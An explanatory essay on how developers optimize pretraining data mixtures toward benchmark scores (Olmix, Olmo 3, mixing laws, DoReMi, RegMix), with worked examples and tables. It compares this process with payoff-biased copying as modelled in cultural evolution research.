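# Data mixture optimization toward benchmark scores, compared with payoff-biased copying

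## Training mixtures, benchmark scores and copying the successful

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers build it in stages, the longest of which is pretraining. During this stage, the model processes trillions of tokens of existing text. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and software then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. The penalty for a poor prediction is called the loss, and the aim of pretraining is to reduce it.

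Developers have to choose the mixture of texts a language model trains on. Ordinary web pages are abundant, while code and mathematics are much scarcer, and the proportions affect what the model does well. Developers increasingly test which mixture gives the best benchmark scores and then train on that mixture. People do something similar when they copy whoever seems to be doing well. Researchers in cultural evolution, which studies how practices spread as people learn from one another, have analyzed this habit since the 1980s and know a fair amount about how it goes wrong.

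### What a mixture is

A domain is a group of training texts that developers treat as one unit when they set the mixture. It can be as broad as "all web pages" or as narrow as "web pages about politics". *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) calls a domain a source if its texts share an origin and a topic if they share a subject.

A mixture over *m* domains is a list of nonnegative shares, *h* = (*h*₁, *h*₂, …, *h*ₘ), that add up to one. These shares are called mixture weights. A training run of *R* tokens takes *h*ᵢ × *R* tokens from domain *i*. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) describes the same arrangement as random sampling, in which each training sequence comes from domain *i* with probability *h*ᵢ and every sequence within that domain is equally likely to be chosen. Because the shares must add up to one, a developer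 who increases the share of code must reduce the share of at least one other domain.

The obvious default is the natural distribution, which weights each domain by its share of the available text. Any other mixture leaves some text out or uses some of it more than once. If domain *i* has *N*ᵢ tokens and weight *h*ᵢ in a run of *R* tokens, each of its tokens appears *h*ᵢ*R*/*N*ᵢ times on average. Chen and colleagues give the example of a mixture with 40% code when code makes up 5% of the available text. If the run is as long as the available text, the model trains on each piece of code eight times.

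Olmo 3 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research institute. Most makers of leading models keep their mixtures private, but the institute published its training text along with the models. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) draw a pretraining mix of 5.93 trillion tokens from a pool of 9.31 trillion that remained after cleaning and removing duplicates. The table compares the pool and the mix. The pool shares and the last column were calculated by division from the paper's token counts.

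| Source | Tokens in the pool | Share of the pool | Tokens in the mix | Share of the mix | Average uses per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 87.4% | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Science PDFs | 972 billion | 10.4% | 805 billion | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Code | 137 billion | 1.5% | 409 billion | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 0.4% | 152 billion | 2.6% | 4.5 |
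| Research papers with their formulas | 21.4 billion | 0.2% | 50.8 billion | 0.9% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 0.04% | 2.51 billion | 0.04% | 0.7 |

The developers included 409 billion tokens of code in the mix, compared with about 87 billion at its natural share. This was more code than the pool contained, so the average piece went through training three times. Mathematical web pages went through four or five times. The developers made room for the extra code and mathematics mostly by cutting ordinary web text. Only 3.15 billion of the pool's 9.67 billion web documents, about a third, went into the mix.

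The developers also reweighted pages within the web row considerably. They sorted the pages into 24 topics, including "Politics", and gave each topic its own weight, sharply increasing the weights of science and software topics. Within each topic, they favored pages that an automatic classifier rated highly. The highest-rated pages could appear up to seven times, and the lowest-rated were dropped. The figure of 0.55 uses per token is therefore an average over pages that were used repeatedly and pages that were never used.

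### What the developers score

Optimizing the data mixture works, at least by the developers' own measure. In a test with one-billion-parameter models, Chen and colleagues found that training on their best mixture matched the final performance of training on the natural distribution in about a third of the steps.

"Performance" there means performance on benchmarks, which are standard tests with known answers, such as sets of school mathematics problems, multiple-choice exam questions or short programming tasks. A benchmark suite is the set of benchmarks whose average score the developers try to improve. The suite for Olmo 3 has 43 tasks, in clusters for mathematics, code and several kinds of question answering. Developers who use one set of tests to choose among many candidates risk fitting their choice to the quirks of those tests. Ettinger and colleagues therefore kept four held-out benchmarks,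 which played no part in choosing the mixture, and did not run Olmo 3 on them until its release.

Counting right answers is a poor way to compare small models, because on many tests they do no better than chance. Developers therefore look at how much probability the model gave to the correct answer. The measure is bits-per-byte:

bits-per-byte = −log₂(probability of the correct answer) ÷ (length of the answer in bytes)

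Suppose the answer to a question is "Paris", which is five bytes long. A model that gives "Paris" a probability of 1/32 is five bits from certainty, since 2⁵ = 32, and scores 5/5 = 1.0. A model that gives it 1/2 is one bit away and scores 1/5 = 0.2. Lower is better, and dividing by length keeps long answers from dominating the average. The score can also improve when the number of right answers doesn't. If the probability rises from 1/32 to 1/16, the score falls from 1.0 to 0.8, even if the model still gives another city a higher probability.

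The developers' goal is to find the list *h* whose model has the lowest bits-per-byte, averaged over the suite. They can't train a full-size model for every candidate. The larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters, spent about 47 days in pretraining and the two short stages that follow it, using 1,024 specialized processors for most of that time. Developers instead train proxy models, which are small models used to predict how a large one would do on the same mixture. The proxies for Olmo 3 had 30 million parameters and trained on 3 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the size and well under a thousandth of the text. The developers fit a mixing law to the proxies' scores. This is a formula that predicts loss or test performance from the mixture weights, and they solve it for the weights with the best predicted score.

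### From text predictor to assistant

After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Later training stages, called post-training, turn it into an assistant. For Olmo 3, these stages took about nine days and consisted of training on example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good output.

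After training, the model responds to people, and some of its responses imply a view of what matters. Asked whether a city should ban cars from its center, it may start with clean air or with shopkeepers' livelihoods. Asked about a friend's bad business plan, it may recommend candor or tact. A model's expressed values are the stances, priorities and moral judgments in its answers. The term leaves open whether the model has values internally.

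Post-training shapes some of these values on purpose. Developers choose the data mixture earlier, to improve skill at mathematics, code and question answering. But the text that gets a larger share was written by particular people for particular purposes, and models learn more from it than facts and syntax. Hillier, Tan and Jiang (2024), in *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents*, point out that training a model to reproduce human writing can also reproduce the biases in it. Changing whose writing the model imitates could therefore change its outlook as well as its test scores.

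### Copying whoever does well

Copying saves people from working everything out for themselves, but it helps only if they choose well what to copy. Copying people at random need not leave anyone better off than learning alone. Nakata, Masumi and Toya (2024), in *Formalising prestige bias*, credit this result with turning researchers' attention to how people choose. One common way to choose is payoff-biased copying, or success bias, which means preferring to copy people or practices that appear successful. It is a good strategy, but it has limits when used alone. *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics* (2024) describes a tournament between learning strategies in which most of the winners combined success bias with individual learning, and success bias alone was not enough to beat the others.

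Direct bias is copying a particular practice because it appears to work better. Indirect bias is choosing a person to copy because of some mark such as success, and taking over that person's other traits too. Nakata and colleagues use the example of someone choosing a tennis racket. Under direct bias, she might notice that larger rackets seem to return more balls and buy a large one, regardless of who else owns one. Under indirect bias, she might buy whatever the club champion plays with, and may well also copy his headband and his habit of bouncing the ball four times before a serve.

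The literature uses "payoff bias" loosely. Nakata and colleagues use it as another name for copying successful people, which makes it a form of indirect bias. *Do non-human animals copy successful and prestigious models?*, a review of the evidence across species, separates "copy-if-better-model" from "copy-if-better-variant" and notes that researchers call both payoff-biased. The difference matters because copying a person, unlike copying a practice that visibly works, can let harmful traits spread.

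Sometimes the two biases are impossible to tell apart from the outside. Mesoudi's online tutorial *Model 4* shows this with a small simulation. Everyone in a population follows practice A or practice B. Followers of B get a payoff of 1 and followers of A get slightly more, 1 + *s*. Each newcomer picks someone from the previous generation to copy, with a probability proportional to that person's payoff. If a share *p* of people follow A, the share in the next generation is

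*p*′ = *p*(1 + *s*) / (1 + *sp*)

If half the population follows A and A has a 10% advantage, A's share rises to 52.4% in one generation and keeps rising along an S-shaped curve until nearly everyone follows A. This is indirect bias, since newcomers choose whom to copy rather than which practice to adopt. Direct bias toward A with the same *s* gives almost the same curve, because a person's payoff in this simulation depends only on the practice they follow.

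Copying successful people can also spread traits that do nothing for their payoff. This is called hitchhiking. Newcomers who copy everything about a successful person take on such a trait too, and if it happened to be common among followers of A at the start, it spreads along with A. The tutorial gives the example of fans who copy a footballer's tattoos, although the tattoos have nothing to do with his goals.

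It is not obvious whether a developer who raises the weight of science pages is more like the buyer of the large racket or the imitator of the champion. The developer selects texts without looking at who wrote them. But a science page brings a style, a set of concerns and perhaps a politics along with its facts, and the developer cannot take only the facts.

### Earlier comparisons, and what is left to test

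Several writers have compared language models to human social learning. Hillier and colleagues describe next-token prediction as arguably a form of imitation and liken training on human feedback to education. Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, compare human culture to models that learn from earlier models' output, where each generation can pass its biases on to the next.

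The closest precedent is Oks's (2026) essay *Language models are weird for the same reason human cultures are weird*. It starts from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's account of how people in Mesoamerica learned to soak maize in an alkaline solution, which prevents a fatal vitamin deficiency. Their imitators could see that the procedure worked but not why, so they copied all of it, including the custom of blowing on the maize before cooking it. Oks argues that post-training has the same effect on models, because it scores an entire answer at once without showing which feature earned the reward. His main example is that OpenAI's models, starting with GPT-5.1, mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors more and more often, as *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports. Oks traces the habit to the training of a "Nerdy" personality, in which metaphors with creatures in them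 had received unusually high rewards.

Oks confines the argument to post-training. He writes that pretraining gives dense feedback, a small correction at every token, and he compares it to biological evolution instead. That is right about the model's parameters, but the feedback on a mixture is coarse. It consists of test scores for a proxy model trained on three billion tokens, and the scores don't show which texts produced them. If coarse feedback makes people and models pick up useless traits along with useful ones, the choice of mixture is exposed to the same problem, at a stage that Oks regards as safe from it.

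Neither the essay nor the two academic papers compares choosing a training mixture with payoff-biased copying, so the comparison is a hypothesis, and it could fail in several places. Much depends on what the measure of success rewards. A successful fisherman catches many fish, which is what his neighbors want too, whereas a benchmark average is a proxy for usefulness and may track it badly. It is also an open question whether choosing a mixture for its benchmark scores shifts the model's expressed values as a side effect, and whether any such shift survives post-training. People who copy the successful sometimes mistake luck for skill or pick up useless or harmful traits, and groups in which everyone copies the same few winners lose their variety. Each of these failures may have a counterpart in training mixtures, but each needs its own evidence.

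## Computing a mixture from small test runs

Developers can't tell how much code a corpus should contain by reading it, so they find out by trial. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) points out that statisticians call such trials mixture experiments. In a mixture experiment, the proportions of the ingredients must add up to one, and researchers test a limited number of blends to predict how the others would perform. Here the ingredients are the domains of training data, and each small training run tests one blend.

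Developers divide the corpus into domains, train many proxy models on different mixtures, fit a mixing law to the proxies' scores, solve that law for the best weights within certain limits, and train the large model on the resulting mixture. When Chen and colleagues designed Olmix, the method behind Olmo 3's mixture, they compared six earlier methods and found that these differed in many of the choices the procedure requires, often without a stated reason. They therefore tested the choices one at a time. For most tests, they split a web corpus into 24 topics, trained one-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, and scored them in bits-per-byte on 52 tasks in mathematics, code and question answering.

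### Dividing the corpus and trying out mixtures

Dividing the data by source takes little work, since developers usually collect each source separately. Dividing it by topic requires a classifier that sorts millions of pages, but it lets developers treat, say, health pages and sports pages differently. Ettinger and colleagues did both for Olmo 3, and set separate weights for topics within the science PDFs and for programming languages within the code. A finer division gives developers more weights to adjust but requires more test runs.

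The developers then train a set of proxy models, called a swarm, each on its own mixture drawn at random around some starting point. Chen and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters. Drawing around the natural distribution led to a final mixture that scored 0.765 bits-per-byte, where lower is better. Drawing around a mixture they already knew to be good gave 0.763, and drawing around a deliberately bad one gave 0.797. A developer who has no good guess can therefore start from the natural distribution and lose very little.

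Chen and colleagues also tested whether every proxy should train on every domain. Results were better when some runs left out some web topics entirely, but for whole sources, they were better when every run included all of them. They suggest this is because some web topics, such as adult content, are worth dropping, whereas developers picked each source for a reason. If every run in a swarm includes every topic, the swarm gives poor evidence about the effect of removing one.

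Olmix fits a law with *m* + 1 unknown numbers per task when there are *m* domains, so it needs at least *m* + 1 runs. Scores are noisy, and more runs average out some of the noise. Chen and colleagues tried one to five times the minimum with 6, 12, 18 and 24 domains. In every case, the error was close to zero from three times the minimum onward. They recommend at least 3(*m* + 1) runs, which comes to 75 for 24 domains. Some earlier work had assumed that the number of runs must grow with the square of the number of domains, which would mean hundreds of runs for 24 domains. Ettinger and colleagues used a slightly more generous rule of thumb, five runs per domain.

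The compute for a training run grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so a swarm of 75 proxies like Olmo 3's takes about 7% as much compute as training a single one-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. That is negligible next to the final run of the larger Olmo 3 model. Much smaller proxies would take even less compute, but they rank mixtures less reliably.

### Fitting a mixing law

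Each proxy yields a list of weights and a score on every task. From these pairs the developers fit a formula for each task *t*:

*f*ₜ(*h*) = *c*ₜ + exp(*a*ₜ₁*h*₁ + *a*ₜ₂*h*₂ + … + *a*ₜₘ*h*ₘ)

Here *f*ₜ(*h*) is the predicted bits-per-byte on task *t* for a proxy trained on mixture *h*. The constant *c*ₜ is the part of the score that no mixture can remove, and the exponential is the part that depends on the mixture. The coefficient *a*ₜᵢ gives the effect of domain *i* on the exponential, and a more negative coefficient means that the domain helps more. Chen and colleagues call this the log-linear law because the logarithm of the exponential is a weighted sum of the shares.

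The exponential produces diminishing returns. Each extra percentage point of a helpful domain removes the same fraction of what is left, so the tenth point helps a little less than the ninth. If scores instead fell in a straight line with each domain's share, the best mixture would always put all the weight on a single domain.

A small example with made-up numbers shows how the fitting works. Suppose the corpus has two domains, code and stories, and the suite has two tasks, one in coding and one in understanding stories. Let *w* be the share of code, so that stories get 1 − *w*. A developer trains three proxies and gets these scores in bits-per-byte:

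| Share of code | Coding task | Story task |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.200 | 1.007 |
| 50% | 0.807 | 1.179 |
| 100% | 0.568 | 1.400 |

Going from no code to half code lowers the coding score by 0.393, and going from half to all code lowers it by another 0.239, which is 0.61 times as much. The exponential exp(−*w*) also shrinks to 0.61 of its size over half the range, since exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.61. Subtracting it from each score leaves 0.2, so the law for the coding task is 0.2 + exp(−*w*). The same steps give 0.4 + exp(−0.5(1 − *w*)) for the story task. Three runs are enough here only because the invented scores contain no noise.

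Fitting one law per task works better than fitting a single law to the average score. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, mixtures from per-task laws scored 0.765 bits-per-byte, against 0.774 for a single law and 0.777 for one law each for mathematics, code and question answering. The example suggests that a single law does worse because more code improves the coding score but worsens the story score, and one exponential cannot fit both.

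Earlier researchers had each proposed a different formula and reported that it fit well. Chen and colleagues found that the ranking of the formulas depends on the number of runs. With 25 runs, a formula based on powers of the shares predicted best. From about 75 runs on, the log-linear formula predicted best. LightGBM, a program that builds many small decision trees and adds up their predictions, still did not fit well after 118 runs. Much of the disagreement between earlier papers may therefore come from differences in how many runs they used.

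### Solving for the weights

The developers now have a formula for every task and look for the weights that give the lowest average. In the example, that average is

½[0.2 + exp(−*w*)] + ½[0.4 + exp(−0.5(1 − *w*))]

Raising the share of code lowers the coding score at the rate exp(−*w*) and raises the story score at the rate 0.5 exp(−0.5(1 − *w*)). The average is lowest where the two rates are equal:

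exp(−*w*) = 0.5 exp(−0.5(1 − *w*))

Taking logarithms of both sides gives −*w* = −0.693 − 0.5 + 0.5*w*, so *w* = 1.193/1.5 ≈ 0.80. The mixture with the best average score is therefore 80% code. It scores 0.977, compared with 0.993 for an even split (lower is better). The improvement comes entirely from coding, where the score falls from 0.807 to 0.651. The model is worse at stories than with an even split, with a score of 1.303 instead of 1.179.

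Now suppose the developer adds a second story task that behaves exactly like the first. Stories count twice, and the condition becomes

exp(−*w*) = exp(−0.5(1 − *w*))

which gives *w* = 1/3. The best share of code drops from 80% to 33%. The corpus and the proxy models are the same as before, and only the list of tests has changed.

Developers also have to respect a limit that the formula ignores, which is the amount of text they have. Text that a model has already seen several times teaches it less each time. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which up to four passes over the same text did almost no harm. Olmix therefore caps each weight. If domain *i* has *N*ᵢ tokens, the run uses *R* tokens, and no domain may go through training more than *k* times on average, then

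*h*ᵢ ≤ *kN*ᵢ/*R*

Suppose the developer in the example has 100 billion tokens of code, plans a run of one trillion tokens, and allows at most four passes over the code. Code's share of the mixture is then capped at 4 × 100 billion / 1 trillion = 0.40. A share of 0.80 would require eight passes. Because the average score keeps improving up to 0.80, the best permitted share is the cap, 0.40. With the second story task in the suite, the best share is one third, which is below the cap, so the cap makes no difference.

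These caps determine some of the weights in real mixtures. Chen and colleagues had 34.06 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and allowed four passes in a planned run of a trillion tokens, so the cap was 13.6%. The final weight equals that cap, up from a natural share of 0.5%. In the version they computed from scratch, Python, Swift and TypeScript code are also exactly at their caps. For these domains, the test scores show only that more would be better, so the supply of text and the developers' choice of *k* set how much the model gets. When Chen and colleagues mixed web topics and loosened the cap step by step, from two passes to no limit, the weight of pages about software development rose steadily and the weight of literature fell. Literature had gained weight under the tight cap mainly because more useful text was in short supply.

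None of the six earlier methods had such a cap, and its effect depends on where developers apply it. Restricting only the proxies' mixtures does not work, because the solver can still pick a mixture that exceeds the cap. In Chen and colleagues' test, it picked one that repeated a domain five times. Restricting both the proxies and the solver kept the mixture within four passes but scored 0.786, while restricting only the solver scored 0.765. The law is apparently more accurate when some proxies have been trained on mixtures that the large run could not use.

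The solver in Olmix minimizes the average predicted score plus a small penalty for moving away from the natural distribution. The penalty is included because predictions from small models are noisy. The only other condition is the cap. If a mixture changes the model in a way that no task in the suite measures, that change doesn't affect the weights.

### Reusing old weights, and what the large model gains

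Developers usually run this procedure more than once, because the mixture goes out of date whenever they add, clean up or drop a source, or split one into topics. Starting over each time takes a new swarm for the full list of domains. Chen and colleagues propose mixture reuse, which freezes the relative weights of the unchanged domains, treats those domains as one, and runs the procedure on that combined domain and the changed ones.

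Suppose a mixture gives three domains 25%, 25% and 50%, and the developers add a fourth domain. They could search for the best four weights from scratch. If they reuse the old mixture, they search for only two weights, one for the old mixture as a whole and one for the new domain. If the best two weights are 40% and 60%, they split the 40% in the old proportions, so the four domains get 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%. When they remove a domain, they scale up the remaining weights and need no new runs.

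To compare the options, Chen and colleagues replayed a typical sequence of changes. They began with 24 web topics, added 15 programming languages and then six other sources, revised one of those six, removed another, and split the science PDFs into 21 topics, which left 64 domains. The table shows how many proxies each approach required and how much better the resulting one-billion-parameter models scored than a model trained on the natural distribution.

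| How the mixture was updated | Proxy runs in total | Improvement in average bits-per-byte |
|---|---|---|
| Computed afresh after each change | 832 | 12.2% |
| Computed afresh, with the fewest possible runs | 267 | 10.8% |
| Old weights reused for most unchanged domains | 272 | 12.0% |
| Old weights reused for all unchanged domains | 216 | 11.6% |
| Old weights reused, with the fewest possible runs | 76 | 9.6% |

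Reusing a mixture works nearly as well as computing one from scratch. With about 270 runs it works better, because the runs are used to estimate fewer unknown weights. The mixture that matched the natural distribution's performance in about 20,000 training steps instead of 61,000 was a reused one.

These gains are percentage improvements in bits-per-byte, not in accuracy. Chen and colleagues measured them on the same tasks they had optimized the mixture for, so the results show how well the procedure improves the scores it targets. The gain also depends heavily on the run length assumed in setting the caps. The table uses caps for one trillion tokens, although the models trained on only 100 billion. With caps for a six-trillion-token run, which is close to Olmo 3's budget, the improvement was about 7%. Longer runs need lower caps on scarce text because they would otherwise run out of it.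 The cap on mathematical web pages, for instance, falls from 13.6% to 2.3%.

Mixture reuse can go wrong when old and new domains help with the same tasks. Chen and colleagues prove that, if the log-linear law holds, the loss from reuse is limited by how far the best relative weights of the old domains have moved since the last update and how strongly the old and new domains affect the same tests. Adding code to a web corpus illustrates both. Web pages about software development had a high weight partly because they were the best available data for programming tasks, and that weight was far too high once the corpus included real code. Recomputing that topic's weight along with the code's removed much of the loss from reuse. The developers had to spot the overlap themselves because the method has no general way to find it.

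Reuse also carries part of an earlier mixture into the final one. When Chen and colleagues reused the weights of all unchanged domains, the relative weights of the 24 web topics came from the first swarm, which included no code files or science PDFs. Later swarms changed the share of web text in the mixture but not the balance between topics such as politics and sports.

### Other ways to find a mixture

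Training a swarm and fitting a law to it became common only after 2023. An influential earlier method, DoReMi, used just two small models and no benchmarks. Ge, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *BiMix*, describe it as alternating between a reference model and a proxy model, and *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, describes the steps that follow. The reference model first trains on a default mixture and shows how low the loss on each domain can reasonably go. The proxy model then trains while the weights change. The method works with the weighted sum

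*h*₁(*ℓ*₁ − *r*₁) + *h*₂(*ℓ*₂ − *r*₂) + … + *h*ₘ(*ℓ*ₘ − *r*ₘ)

where *ℓ*ᵢ is the proxy's current loss on domain *i* and *r*ᵢ is the reference model's loss on it. Training pushes this sum down by improving the proxy. After each step, the method pushes the sum back up by moving weight to the domains where the proxy lags furthest behind the reference. Such a contest between lowering and raising the same quantity is called minimax optimization. At the end, the developers average the weights over the whole run and use the average as the fixed mixture for the large model.

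DoReMi thus gives more weight to text that the proxy still predicts badly but could learn to predict better. It rewards good prediction across all domains and uses no outside measure of success. It also takes a fair amount of compute. A single round, with models of about 280 million parameters, took Ge and colleagues 670 hours of processor time. DoGE, another method from 2023, also uses one or two small runs. It estimates which domains' training steps most reduce the loss on the domains that the developers care about.

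Two methods from 2024 established the approach that Olmix refined. Data Mixing Laws supplied the formula. In its original form, the loss on domain *i* is

*L*ᵢ(*h*) = *c*ᵢ + *k*ᵢ exp(*t*ᵢ₁*h*₁ + *t*ᵢ₂*h*₂ + … + *t*ᵢₘ*h*ₘ)

Chen and colleagues dropped the factor *k*ᵢ because it is redundant. The weights add up to one, so multiplying the exponential by *k*ᵢ has the same effect as adding the logarithm of *k*ᵢ to every coefficient inside it. They also applied the formula to benchmark tasks, whereas it had originally been used mainly to predict the loss on training domains.

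RegMix, the other method, trained 512 proxies with one million parameters each on mixtures of 17 domains, giving each proxy a billion tokens. It then used LightGBM to predict results from the mixture weights, sampled many new mixtures and kept those with the best predictions. LightGBM makes few assumptions about the shape of the relationship, which helps when the shape is unknown but is a drawback when there are few runs.

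Ge and colleagues' BiMix took the opposite route and assumed a great deal. Its law for the loss on domain *i* is

*L*ᵢ = (*A*ᵢ/*h*ᵢ^*α*ᵢ) × (*B*ᵢ/*s*^*β*ᵢ + *C*ᵢ)

where *s* is the number of training steps and the other symbols are constants to fit. The loss on a domain depends only on that domain's own share and on the length of training. This makes the law easy to fit from a handful of runs, but it can't express that more mathematics might help with code. It also breaks down when a domain's share is zero, because the predicted loss becomes infinite.

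Most of the newer methods aim to reduce the computation the search needs. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) avoids a separate training run for each mixture. It starts with a set of component models and averages their parameters in a mixture's proportions to create a proxy for that mixture. The proxy's score is its average rank on a suite of benchmarks for language understanding, mathematics and code. *FastMix* (2026) searches by gradient descent, the same step-by-step adjustment used to train the model, and cuts the search from hundreds of hours of processor time to about one. As these searches need less computation, developers can tune their mixtures more often and to more tests.

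### Changing the weights during training

All the methods so far keep one mixture for the whole run. Online methods adjust the weights while the model trains, for example by giving more weight to domains on which it is still improving. This avoids some or all of the test runs, but the developers have to monitor progress on each domain during an expensive run. *RegMix-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. It uses the proxy runs' losses from throughout training, not only at the end, to predict the best mixture for each stage. A developer can plan the whole schedule beforehand or adapt it during the large run. With a one-billion-parameter model and 25 billion tokens, the RegMix-D schedule did better than RegMix's fixed mixture, even with 128 proxies instead of 512.

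The order in which a model sees its training text matters because the model can forget. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained several 1.5-billion-parameter models on the same amounts of text, 26.25 billion tokens of general knowledge and 3.75 billion of mathematics, and tested them on multiple-choice exam questions and school mathematics problems. The model that got the mathematics last solved 36.6% of the mathematics problems, the model that got it first solved 0.8%, and a model trained on a steady 7:1 mixture solved 27.7%. On the exam questions, they scored 29.5%, 31.8% and 31.4%, respectively.

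Raising a domain's share of the mixture shows the model more text from that domain and gives errors on that domain more influence over how the parameters change. The second effect doesn't require more text. Li and colleagues then kept the steady 7:1 mixture but counted each mathematics error twice as heavily. The model solved 38.6% of the mathematics problems, and its exam score rose to 32.3%. They later built a method that sets these multipliers automatically, in inverse proportion to the square root of each domain's current loss. On a larger run of 240 billion tokens with code added, the method improved scores on all five benchmarks they tested, by 7.8 percentage points on average.

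For the comparison with copying, then, the mixture weights don't fully describe how much each group of texts influences a model. Two developers can publish the same mixture but give its parts different emphasis in training. A record of token counts, like the one for Olmo 3, shows how often the model saw each kind of text, but any multipliers would appear only in the training settings.

### Why mixing laws take their shape

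Mixing laws began as curves chosen because they fit the data. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) offers a theory of why they have the shape they do. The theory treats each domain as a long list of skills, ordered from common to rare. Most domains share the common skills, such as basic grammar and simple logic, while the rare ones are specific to each domain. A model can learn only a limited number of skills, and it learns those that reduce its training loss the most.

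Once the model has learned the shared skills, the domains compete for its remaining capacity. If developers raise the proportion of code, rare code skills come up more often in training, so learning them reduces the loss more. The model then learns more of them and fewer of the rare skills used only in stories. Dai and Zheng call this capacity competition. It explains why the loss on one domain depends on the weights of all the others, a dependence that BiMix's law leaves out.

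Competition for room cannot be the whole explanation, though. Training on a mixture already minimizes the sum of the domains' losses, weighted by their shares. If competition were all that mattered, developers who cared equally about two domains should simply train on equal amounts of each. Real experiments often find otherwise, and so did the worked example, where two equally important tasks called for 80% code. Dai and Zheng's second factor is noise. A model that has met a skill only a few times learns it imprecisely, and the imprecision fades faster in some domains than in others. The best mixture therefore shifts toward the domains that are harder to learn. Their law for the loss on domain *i* has a term for each factor:

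*L*ᵢ ≈ *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ^(−*b*ᵢ) + *A*ᵢ(*Dh*ᵢ)^(−*a*ᵢ) + *E*ᵢ

In the first term, *x*ᵢ is how far down domain *i*'s list of skills the model gets, which depends on all the weights. In the second, *Dh*ᵢ is the number of training tokens from domain *i*, where *D* is the total number of training tokens. *E*ᵢ is the loss that remains however large the model and the corpus are.

Dai and Zheng tested the law on 64 one-billion-parameter models, each trained on a different mixture of 17 domains. After fitting it to some of the models, they predicted the losses of the others with an average error of 1.5%. The error was 2.2% for the best earlier formula and 7.0% for the exponential formula from Data Mixing Laws. The law also has fewer fitted numbers, 85 in this test against 323 for the exponential formula. In another test, they fitted it to models with 122 million parameters and used it to choose a mixture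 for a model about eight times as large. That mixture did as well as one chosen with a rival law fitted to data that included models of the larger size.

The exponential formula did poorly in Dai and Zheng's test, although Chen and colleagues found its close relative the most accurate of all. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Dai and Zheng predicted how well a model continues text from each training domain, while Chen and colleagues predicted scores on benchmark tasks. The poor result also depends on how error is measured. In absolute terms, the exponential formula's error was 0.059, close to the 0.052 of the best earlier formula.

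The theory covers only the losses on the domains in the mixture, and Dai and Zheng leave benchmark tasks to future work. It can explain why more code makes a model worse at predicting stories, but not yet why a given benchmark score changes as it does with the amount of code, stories or science pages. For benchmark scores, which developers optimize, the log-linear law is still only an empirical fit.

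## How far reweighting resembles payoff-biased copying

A developer who raises the share of code in a training mixture because it improves a proxy model's scores seems to act like someone who copies whoever is doing well. The strength of the resemblance depends on the details of both processes, and theorists have described payoff-biased copying precisely enough to compare the two step by step. Experimenters have looked for this kind of copying in adults, children, monkeys and chimpanzees.

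### How a better practice spreads

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson set out the main models of biased copying in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). They worked as population geneticists do. They wrote down how each newcomer picks up a practice and then calculated how the practice's share of the population changes from one generation to the next. Rendell, Fogarty and colleagues (2011), in *Cognitive culture*, restate their model of direct bias. Each newcomer meets a few randomly chosen people and is somewhat more likely to take up practice A than its frequency among them would suggest. If a share *p* of the population follows A, the share in the next generation is

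*p*′ = *p* + *Bp*(1 − *p*)

where *B* is the strength of the bias. The change is largest when the population is evenly split. It vanishes when everyone or no one follows A, because newcomers then have nothing to choose between.

Copying successful people leads to almost the same equation. In the simulation from *Model 4*, where followers of A earn 1 + *s* and everyone else earns 1, the recursion is *p*′ = *p*(1 + *s*)/(1 + *sp*). Subtracting *p* from both sides gives a change of *sp*(1 − *p*)/(1 + *sp*), which is Boyd and Richerson's expression with a slightly smaller *B*. With *s* = *B* = 0.1 and an evenly split population, A's share rises to 52.4% under the simulation's recursion and 52.5% under Boyd and Richerson's equation.

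The recursion is easiest to understand through the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), the number of followers of A for each follower of B. The odds grow by a factor of 1 + *s* each generation. If 1% of people initially follow A and A has a 10% advantage, its share grows as follows.

| Generation | Odds of A to B | Share following A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 0.026 | 2.6% |
| 20 | 0.068 | 6.4% |
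| 30 | 0.18 | 15.0% |
| 40 | 0.46 | 31.4% |
| 50 | 1.2 | 54.2% |
| 60 | 3.1 | 75.5% |
| 80 | 20.7 | 95.4% |
| 100 | 139 | 99.3% |

Practice A needs 49 generations to win a majority, and for the first 20 it is hardly noticeable.

These equations describe whole populations. In *Why Imitate, and if so, How?* (1996, published as a journal article in 1998), the economist Karl Schlag worked out how one person should decide after seeing one other person's result. In his setting, people repeatedly choose among the same actions, whose payoffs are uncertain but stay between known limits *α* and *ω*. After each round, everyone sees the action and payoff of one other person, and nobody remembers earlier rounds. Schlag looked for rules that never lower a person's expected payoff, whatever the actions pay.

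The obvious rule, copying anyone who did better, fails this test. It works when chance affects every action alike, but not when some actions are riskier than others. Suppose a safe action always pays 40, while a risky one pays 100 with a probability of 45% and otherwise nothing, for a higher average of 45. When users of the two actions meet, the risky action's user sees a better result and switches 55% of the time, while the safe action's user does so only 45% of the time. The population therefore moves toward the safe action until everyone uses it, even though it pays less on average.

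Schlag's solution is to switch with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs:

probability of switching = (*y* − *x*)/(*ω* − *α*) if *y* > *x*, and 0 otherwise

Here *x* is the person's own payoff and *y* is the other's. In the example, users of the safe action now switch with probability 0.45 × 60/100 = 0.27, and users of the risky action switch with probability 0.55 × 40/100 = 0.22. The net flow of 0.05 goes to the better action and equals the difference in average payoffs (5) divided by the payoff range (100).

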